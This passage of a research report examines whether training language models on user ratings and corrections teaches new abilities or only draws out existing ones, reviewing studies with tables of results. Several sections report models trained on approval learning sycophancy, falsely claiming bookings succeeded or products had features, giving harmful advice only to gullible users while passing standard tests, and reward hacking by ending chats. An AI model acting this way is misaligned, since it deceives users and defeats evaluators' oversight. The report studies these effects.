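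The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit, but he was working from OpenAI's public account. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

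The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version based on the positive test results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

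People in the A/B test liked the model, and the test may have measured their approval accurately, but OpenAI still had to withdraw the model within days. A rise in approval therefore doesn't establish that a new version is a better product, let alone a more capable model.

The episode provides almost no evidence about whether the sycophantic version was more or less capable than its predecessor. OpenAI's offline tests cover maths and coding, and the company gave no sign that results on them had got worse, but it published no scores. Lambert raises the possibility that the sycophantic version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

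*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a second production test with a similar outcome. It compared three versions of a chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The researchers had trained two of them, one more aggressively than the other, to earn "Love" reactions from users. The more aggressively they trained the chatbot, the more of these reactions it received. When they read its responses, they found that the training had mainly changed its personality. The most aggressively trained version had also started ending conversations unnecessarily, a form of reward hacking similar to Cursor's needless questions.

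### Rating advice before seeing the result

Users often rate an answer before they find out whether it was any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured how much this matters for shopping advice by training two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. One learned from the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the other from their satisfaction after a simulation of what they bought and whether it met their needs. A larger language model played the customer in both cases.

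Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions to choose a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot straight away. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. True utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

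| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average to buy nothing, yet the two chatbots received equal ratings at the end of the conversation. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

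In *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how the training had changed the model's statements by varying the product information it received. When this information did not indicate whether a product had the feature, the original model claimed the feature was present in 20.9% of cases, and the version trained on immediate satisfaction did so in 84.5%. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

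The model did not seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and used its answer probabilities to estimate what it internally treated as true. These estimates remained much more accurate than its statements to customers. Its advice got worse because it stopped reporting the information available to it, so this was mostly a change in propensity. Someone who tested only the advice could have mistaken this for a loss of ability.

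### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to treat the few users who can be fooled differently from the majority, who would be angry if it lied to them. The majority's ratings may therefore not discourage the model from lying to the few.

In one study, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations concerned personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In the booking conversations, the reservation system returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out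 of the trip.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. They also gave the model notes about each user's character. The model learned to give harmful answers to the gameable users and sensible ones to everyone else. In one pair of prompts, a man had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model told him to assert his dominance when the notes described him as gullible, but when they described him as independent, it praised him for facing the problem and offered to help him find its causes.

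Average scores are bad at detecting harmful behaviour that targets gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, a test of 500 typical conversations would include only about ten of them, and a test without notes on the user's character might not trigger the behaviour at all. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and their harmful models often scored about the same as the original. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original.

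Removing bad examples before training helped only in some cases. When another model filtered out harmful booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying but steered more users away from booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful answers.

The simulated users are the main weakness of this study. The researchers instructed them to reward certain harmful answers, and acknowledge that this feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how much of it a real company collects. The researchers also did not measure whether the models became better or worse at difficult tasks.

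### Why approval is still worth having

Users' approval is still some evidence that an answer is good. Even after withdrawing the update, OpenAI called the thumbs signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, even though the researchers had written the prompts to elicit agreement. In the programming experiment, people's verdicts correlated with true correctness at 0.49. Although that is far from perfect, such verdicts provide a lot of information when millions of users supply them for free.

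The corrected reading experiment is the best evidence that training on people's preferences can make a model more accurate. Training against a reward model based on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points once the passage was available. The reward model had learned enough from people's votes to push the model towards correct answers. The gain was on the task the model was trained on, so it is weak evidence about whether the model would improve on other tasks.

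Approval also depends on qualities that a correctness score doesn't measure. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness alone picked better answers but explained them badly, and a reader with three minutes couldn't tell whether to believe it. A clear explanation makes an answer more useful to that reader, but it also makes a wrong answer more convincing.

How much a rating reflects correctness depends on what the user can check before giving it. A shop owner can see at once that a model's formula leaves out December, so her complaint is good evidence about that formula. Her rating of a lease summary is mostly evidence about its style, unless she reads the lease. A developer who pools the two kinds of rating will train partly on correctness and partly on appearance, in proportions that depend on what users ask.

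Satisfaction ratings given after the outcome is known are a better training signal, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment the benefit extended beyond shopping. On a test of hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported), the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate satisfaction 0.43, and the version trained on satisfaction after the outcome 0.50. The additional training used only shopping conversations. The gain is modest, comes from one small model with simulated customers, and may reflect a habit of answering more honestly rather than new knowledge. But it appeared on tasks that the training had not targeted, which a rise in users' ratings alone could not have shown.

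## Bringing out abilities the model already had

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training taught a chatbot to stop reporting product information it had. Training can also do the reverse and get a model to use an ability it rarely shows.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 counted happy numbers far better when told to think step by step, and with a good system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never solving the car wash question to usually solving it. In some SaliTrap failures, models had the knowledge that should have prevented the error. If a developer trained such a model to do by default what it already did when prompted well, users would correctly find it much better. A tester who already used the better prompt would measure little change.

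Elicitation is therefore a middle case. It makes the model more useful, but the model could already do the task when someone asked differently or gave it several tries.

### The user's next message as a hint

Users often give the model a better prompt only after it has answered. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from itself under more favourable conditions.

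The method takes a conversation, the model's reply and the user's next message. It adds that next message to the original prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new reply. Instead, the software goes through the old reply one token at a time and calculates how probable the model finds each token with the hint and without it. The advantage of token i is

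A_i = log [ P(token i, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token i, given the conversation alone) ]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It makes these changes for the prompt without the hint, so the model learns to answer straight away as it would have answered after the complaint.

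In the paper's example, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that seeing the complaint raises the probability the model gives "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers the probability it gives the comma after it from 0.90 to 0.09 (these numbers are invented). The advantages are log(0.88/0.80), or about 0.1, and log(0.09/0.90), or about −2.3. Training barely changes the probability of "YES" but strongly discourages the comma, where the unwanted explanation began. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have penalized the correct word too.

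The teacher here is the same model with the follow-up message added to its input, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a stronger model. This also limits what the model can learn. The small models in Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiment could copy a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, but here any improvement has to come from skill the model already has or from information in the follow-up.

The complaint about water contains no new information, because it repeats an instruction from the prompt. The model could already follow that instruction but hadn't, so this is pure elicitation. Other follow-ups do add information. A programmer who pastes in an error message reports what happened when the code ran, which the model couldn't have known. A user who says that the latest version of a library no longer has a certain function may be supplying a fact the model never saw in training. A preference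 for short answers is also new information, though about the user rather than the world.

The amount of detail in the feedback seems to matter a lot. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared three kinds of feedback for training a model to solve problems. Self-distillation with a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt beat reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards by 16 points. It also beat self-distillation with a reference solution by 5 points, apparently because the critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning had failed. But the critiques came from another model, and most users don't write anything so thorough. A message like "still wrong" is much closer to a right-or-wrong reward.

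Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested follow-up messages unrelated to the model's reply. When a user asked for an email and then asked about 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero, so changes of subject do little harm. Afterthoughts are more of a problem. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative advantages. The model may be learning how people like their work emails, or only one person's second thoughts, like the request for a labelled axis in Liu and colleagues' data.

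### What 14,000 conversations changed

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of roughly 3% of the WildChat conversations, chosen for signs that the user was dissatisfied, corrected the model or asked for a revision. The 14,000 conversations they used contained about 50,000 follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged replies, so the models in training were re-evaluating other models' answers.

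AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own, with a correction for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. ArenaHard-v2 contains hard prompts, mostly in maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column gives the results of using a random sample of WildChat of the same size instead of the filtered conversations.

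| | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-8B after, unfiltered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

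The smaller model's results look like elicitation. It gained 8.2 points on a test of how much a judge likes its answers and 1.3 on following instructions, while its knowledge score did not change and its maths and coding got slightly worse. The 8.2-point gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) by trying four values on this model.

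The larger model is a harder case because it improved on every test. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that informative corrections can strengthen other capabilities too, and they could be right. But the main evidence for added knowledge is a gain of 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions, where each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points. This gain and the one on hard prompts both disappeared when the model was trained on unfiltered conversations. Even if the MMLU-Pro gain is real, the model may have learned to work more carefully with what it already knew, since the test lets it write out its reasoning.

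The gains didn't come from imitating GPT-4. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2.

The clearest evidence of elicitation comes from a separate experiment on personal taste, in which a language model simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners. After only 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. The original did about as well as the trained model when its prompt described the user's taste, so it could already write that way, and training supplied the user's preference. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so these win rates can't show whether the answers became more accurate. The abstract of the ICML version of *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* stresses personalisation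 and continual adaptation, and doesn't mention the benchmark gains.

### Solving a problem once in many tries

Another way to find a hidden ability is to ask a model the same question many times. Researchers have used this method to study reinforcement learning on maths and programming, the training that produced reasoning models. Some argue that this training gives models no new reasoning ability and only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

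These studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems a computer can check rather than on user data. They are still indirect evidence about user data, because if training on a reliable signal adds no new ability, training on thumbs-up ratings seems less likely to. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a user's message can contain a new fact, unlike a right-or-wrong reward.

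The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one 40% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

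| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 21% | 59% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

After training, the model is twice as good for a user who asks once, but the old model would be better for someone who can ask a hundred times and check every answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossover in real models. It compared base models (models before the reinforcement learning) with their trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, the average success rate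 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

On a 2024 maths competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. They found, however, that pass@k rises when a model learns from an outside source through distillation. A model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k.

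Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, gave different evidence for elicitation by getting most of the improvement without any training. Their algorithm picks a random point in a draft answer, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep whichever version the model assigns a higher probability. Repeating this many times approximates raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. The algorithm never checks correctness. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per question.

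| | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, less random word choice | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, new algorithm | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Improvement on a task that training didn't target can also come from drawing out abilities the model already had. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the score in the programming column by 21 points. The untrained model scored higher still when the researchers sampled from it differently, so the gain isn't strong evidence of a new general skill.

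The algorithm generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its extra computation once, during training.

### Replies to the elicitation view

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME, the competition behind several of these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used another model to check the reasoning behind each correct answer, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was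 less clear on two easier tests, and it had no lead on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model was only guessing. They read its solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school maths problems, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. They also saw the crossover in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing probably explains much of the base model's late gains on the AIME, but it can't explain the pattern everywhere. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids the problem by counting a question as solved only if a set proportion of the attempts succeed.

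Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a model can learn to solve new problems even while the total number it can solve falls. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate per attempt is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 for it, but can make the model's solutions less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

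They then concentrated training on problems that the model rarely or never solved. At k = 256, the trained model roughly matched the base model on three maths tests and beat it on the 2025 AIME, by 63.3% to 53.3%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so that lead is three problems. The experiment is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can add some ability and doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but it is little evidence that the gain is large. It also used only one training set and models of about seven billion parameters.

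A third reply is that training does sharpen existing skills, but that the result is no less new. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, that rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. To test this, they invented algebraic systems that couldn't have been in the models' earlier training data, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on single operations predicted success on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, including some of the single operations.

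Whether this is a new ability depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would still solve the problem about 27% of the time in 128 attempts, and almost certainly would in a few thousand. Yue and colleagues would say the model could solve it all along, but someone making the usual number of attempts would be unlikely to see it succeed.

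In most of these studies, nobody outside the company that built the base model knows what was in its pre-training data. The most informative reply comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who controlled all of their models' training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, they trained tiny models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

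On problems of the lengths covered in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the training problems were slightly too long for the model, at 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose both on those and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training directly on problems of 17 to 20 operations did not have this effect because they were too hard, and the reward has nothing to reinforce when none of a model's attempts succeeds.

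The researchers found a similar threshold when they changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skill over to a new setting if simple examples from that setting had made up at least 1% of pre-training, but not if they had made up only 0.1%.

So both sides may be describing real effects, but on different tasks. Pre-training covers standard maths tests well, and on these, later training mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. It can extend those abilities on tasks just beyond what the model can reliably do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reaches much the same view and calls success "highly contingent" on how close the base model already is to the task.

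Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve larger puzzles and find solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to chain more steps together only if they had first seen examples of two-part chains. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on maths problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supported the elicitation view by finding that training changed which answers models gave, while their internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same.

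Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so we can't tell from it what the largest developers' training achieves. But Cursor reports that with Composer 2, a commercial product, the best of several attempts improved along with the average.

### Whether better elicitation is a real gain

The argument that a better first answer is a real gain in capability starts from how people use models. The shop owner asks for a formula once. It doesn't help her if the model could have produced the right one on its fortieth attempt, because she would have to test forty formulas to find it. Without an automatic checker, a user depends on pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is useful to developers, who want to know what a model might become. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*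 (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k because such models can solve hard problems even when they seldom succeed.

Reliability also matters more as jobs get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a twenty-step job without a mistake 36% of the time. One that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. A user would say that only the second model can do the job, so the two seem to differ in capability.

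However, elicitation can improve a model only so far. Once a model gives its best answer every time, its developer can't improve it further this way, whereas a model that has learned something new may be able to build on it. Elicitation also makes comparisons misleading, since one model can outperform another just because its developer has done more to bring out what it knows. Some researchers therefore give every model equal practice before testing. Training that helps people who ask once can also hurt people who ask many times, such as a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, if the model no longer produces rare solutions.

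Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the new model with. Elicitation makes it much better than the old model answering an ordinary prompt once, but perhaps no better than the old model given a good prompt and many attempts. The first comparison reflects what users experience, but showing that training taught the model something new requires the second.

Elicitation can still raise general capability if it makes the model more reliable on a wide enough range of tasks. A model that learns from complaints to answer YES or NO questions in one word has improved only slightly. If the same complaints taught it to reread every instruction before answering, it would also do better on many tasks that no user had given it.

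## When learning from users adds general ability

Elicitation can only bring out what a model already has, but users' messages can also teach it something new, as when a pharmacist tells a chatbot that its dosing table is out of date.

Conversation logs contain failed attempts, often with an explanation of what went wrong, whereas most published text is finished work. When a model lacks some ability, its developers usually have to notice the gap and add training data by hand. The Google DeepMind study *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many of the remaining failures, the missing knowledge probably already exists, "distributed across the model's user base".

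Users also bring a wide range of problems. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 500 requests from real users in WildChat with 500 from each of two developer-built training datasets. They measured how much the requests in each sample differed in meaning. WildChat's requests were the most varied, scoring 0.865, only slightly above the next-highest score of 0.848. The remaining dataset scored 0.751.

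### How many corrections could teach one method

Learning only facts from users would make a model better informed but not more capable in general. User data adds general ability only if corrections on some tasks also help with others, and there is a reasonable argument that they can.

Suppose 10,000 users each complain that a model left out the end of something, such as the last month of a year, the final clause of a lease or the bottom row of a table. Training on each correction changes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction. Each change has a part shared by all the corrections, of size c, and a part specific to that correction, of typical size e. After n corrections, the shared parts add up to n × c. The specific parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so they add up to only about √n × e.

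If the part that each correction shares with the others (c) is a tenth the size of the part specific to it (e), a single correction is mostly about one lease or one table. Over 10,000 corrections, the shared parts add up to 1,000e, while the specific parts partly cancel and come to about 100e. The model might then have a habit of checking that it has reached the end of a document, which would help even with documents that nobody complained about.

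Real training is messier than this sum, and the sum applies equally to bad lessons. Training will strengthen whatever the corrections share, whether that is a bias toward agreement or, in complaints about the car wash question, the answer "drive". The argument shows that many narrow corrections can teach something general, but whether it is worth learning depends on what the corrections have in common.

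### Learning to use a correction

Klissarov and colleagues provide some of the best experimental evidence that practice with corrections can teach a transferable method. They turned maths problems into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the solution. When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher comments without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. Reinforcement learning rewards the student for reaching the right answer within a set number of turns.

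One version of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, was trained this way, and another was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem. The two were about equally good at solving new maths problems on the first try, but the version trained on conversations pulled further ahead with each round of comments. On programming problems, which neither version had trained on, ordinary training barely helped, while training on conversations improved the later attempts.

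Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, also trained only on maths conversations, but it improved at programming, logic puzzles, navigating mazes, poker and Wordle. Klissarov and colleagues found that models without this training tended to repeat their first answer after a correction, and that the trained ones were more likely to change it.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that the benefit came from the conversations and not just from more practice at maths. But the teacher always knew the solution or could see the results of tests on the student's program, whereas real users often know only that something looks wrong. Much of the improvement also appears only when someone corrects the model. To reduce that dependence, the researchers trained a model to predict the teacher's comments as well, so that it could criticise and correct its own work.

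### Real users and simulated ones

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried two ways of learning from real conversations. Both use a persona, a short summary of one user's preferences that a language model writes from that user's past conversations.

In the first method, the model uses a complaint about its reply to rewrite that reply. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. In the second method, which doesn't require a complaint, the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model, given the persona, scores each one. Training then favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest.

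They started from the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a fair comparison with the first method, they also had the model write new replies without seeing the complaint or its earlier answer. Other language models acted as judges, and the table gives the resulting win rates or scores based on them. UserEval uses held-out conversations with WildChat users.

| | Original model | New replies, complaint hidden | Rewrites, complaint visible |
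| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| ArenaHard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Seeing the complaints added nearly 6 points on UserEval but only 0.5 and 1.2 on the two standard tests. The second method had a similar result. It reached 77.9 on AlpacaEval, but a reward model that knew nothing about the user got the trained model to 77.0. What users said about themselves and about the replies therefore mostly helped the model suit those users. (The requests came from users in every version, so these comparisons can't show how much the requests themselves contributed.)

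The first method also relied heavily on reward models to throw out bad examples. Without that filter, it gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard ones.

The reasoning results look much more like a gain in general ability, but they come from a separate experiment without real users. Jin and colleagues had no public collection of real conversations about difficult reasoning, so they took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user then made remarks like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model rewrote its solution. These are the scores before and after training.

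| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva (maths and science) | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| Average | 26.5% | 31.8% |

The model trained only on maths but got better at general science questions, so the improvement transferred. The cause is less clear, because Jin and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original. They left out the version that rewrites solutions without seeing the complaint, which had achieved nearly the whole gain on the standard tests. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the model learned anything from the remarks about faulty steps, or whether rewriting 10,000 solutions without them would have worked as well.

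Some of the improvement may also be elicitation. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored barely higher. A model that starts so low can gain several points just by working through its answers more carefully.

The simulated users were also unusually reliable, because their complaints were based on marks from people who had checked every step. Jin and colleagues report no reasoning scores for the models they trained on real conversations. Their experiments show that feedback from real users can make a model suit people better, and that training on maths corrections can improve other kinds of reasoning, but they don't show that feedback from real users improves reasoning.

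### Which feedback should change the model

One message from a user can call for several changes. For example, a user might ask for a short explanation of how vaccines work, then reply that one of the facts is wrong, the answer is too long, a comparison with cooking would help, and they would also like a poem. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into points and sort them into three groups.

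- A *fix* is something that every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as getting the fact right or keeping the answer short.
- A *spec* is an optional refinement, such as the comparison with cooking. Some valid answers include it and others don't.
- A *null* gives no reliable guidance about the original request. It may be a new task, like the poem, or be too vague to use.

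To state the rule formally, let V be the set of all fully valid answers to a request, and let V_c be the set of answers in V that also satisfy the user's point c. The point is a fix if V_c equals V and a spec if V_c is only part of V.

Li, Pan and colleagues then trained two small add-ons to a model. The first learns from fixes and changes how the model answers by default. The second learns from specs and either leaves the finished answer alone or suggests a refinement that suits the request. Nulls don't push the model towards anything.

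The researchers had Qwen3-8B sort the points in real users' feedback. It labelled only 19.4% as fixes, with 42.9% as specs and 37.7% as nulls, so roughly four in five gave no reason to change the model's default behaviour. Some of the labels will be wrong because the model was sorting the same feedback it would learn from, but the overall result is consistent with the afterthoughts and changes of subject that other researchers found in these logs.

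After training on 15,000 examples of feedback from real users, the larger Ministral3-14B gained about 3.8 points on instruction following and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.1. Sending fixes and specs through the same add-on lowered the instruction-following and AlpacaEval scores by about 2 points each. The instruction-following drop is only about twice the variation between training runs, so the evidence that specs need separate treatment is decent but not overwhelming.

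Li, Pan and colleagues suspect that MMLU-Pro scores stayed flat because the conversations contained few tasks requiring knowledge-heavy reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding such tasks, and light training often leaves scores on this kind of test unchanged. Still, real feedback hardly changed the MMLU-Pro score here, and the gain Kleine Buening and colleagues found with another method was within the margin of error, while Jin and colleagues' simulated maths users raised the score by 5.2 points.

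Part of the explanation may be that simulated users give better feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues had a language model judge whether feedback was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on. Simulated feedback passed for 97% of the tasks, but real feedback for only 50%. The gap was almost as large when they compared similar kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a model would learn from the same number of real conversations. Most of the experiments that found large gains used simulated users.

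The sorting rule also doesn't determine how broadly a model should apply a fix. If a user asks for monthly totals and then says "You left out December," the comment is clearly a fix. But the model could learn from it to include December, to include every month, or to check that any summary covers all of its data, and only the last of these would help it summarize a lease.

### Whether "outside the training data" is a moving line

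This report counts a model as generally capable only if it succeeds on some tasks that training didn't target. A defender of user data could object that this condition is unfair, because whenever a model learns a new kind of task, critics count that task as trained and ask for another. The defender could add that if users keep bringing new tasks and developers keep training on them, the model will eventually handle nearly everything people want, and it isn't obvious what more generality could be.

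*Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, gives this objection some support. Models have long been able to handle test questions that don't closely resemble their training examples, including new phrasings and misspellings. Developers who have only a description of a kind of task can now create data that improves a model on it. "Outside the training distribution" therefore has no fixed meaning, and the post proposes treating generalisation as the degree to which a model can correctly extend what it has seen.

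We credit doctors with general medical ability even though medical school covered most of the diseases they treat. People generalise far better in some areas than in others, and shash42 suggests that this depends on how much evolution had to prepare them for each.

Adding more tasks can't cover every combination of skills, though. 1,000 separate skills can be combined into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and no log will contain a good example of each. If a model can combine skills it learned separately, training it on many of them also prepares it for a huge range of tasks that no user ever brought. Otherwise, the developer will always lag behind what users ask for. According to shash42, models handle many unfamiliar coding requests, especially ones that combine familiar kinds, but people keep wanting slightly different things and models don't always keep up.

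Chollet's distinction between having a skill and acquiring one is the standard answer to the coverage argument. Two models might both be able to do the same 1,000 kinds of task, but when a new tax form appears, one learns to fill it in from five examples while the other needs 5,000. The models had the same coverage before the form appeared, so generality must involve more than coverage.

That seems right to me as a point about what generality means, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version of the argument. A model that has seen 200 other tax forms will probably learn the new one faster. Chollet's measure gives less credit for this because it accounts for that experience. The discount makes sense in a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't matter to an accountant who wants to know whether the model can handle next year's forms.

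The two sides are also closer than they seem. The essay concludes that models will fill their remaining gaps when they can learn quickly from interactions, and that this would be "true general intelligence". Chollet could agree with most of that. Klissarov and colleagues' experiment is relevant to both views because the model got better at learning from corrections, including on tasks far from its training.

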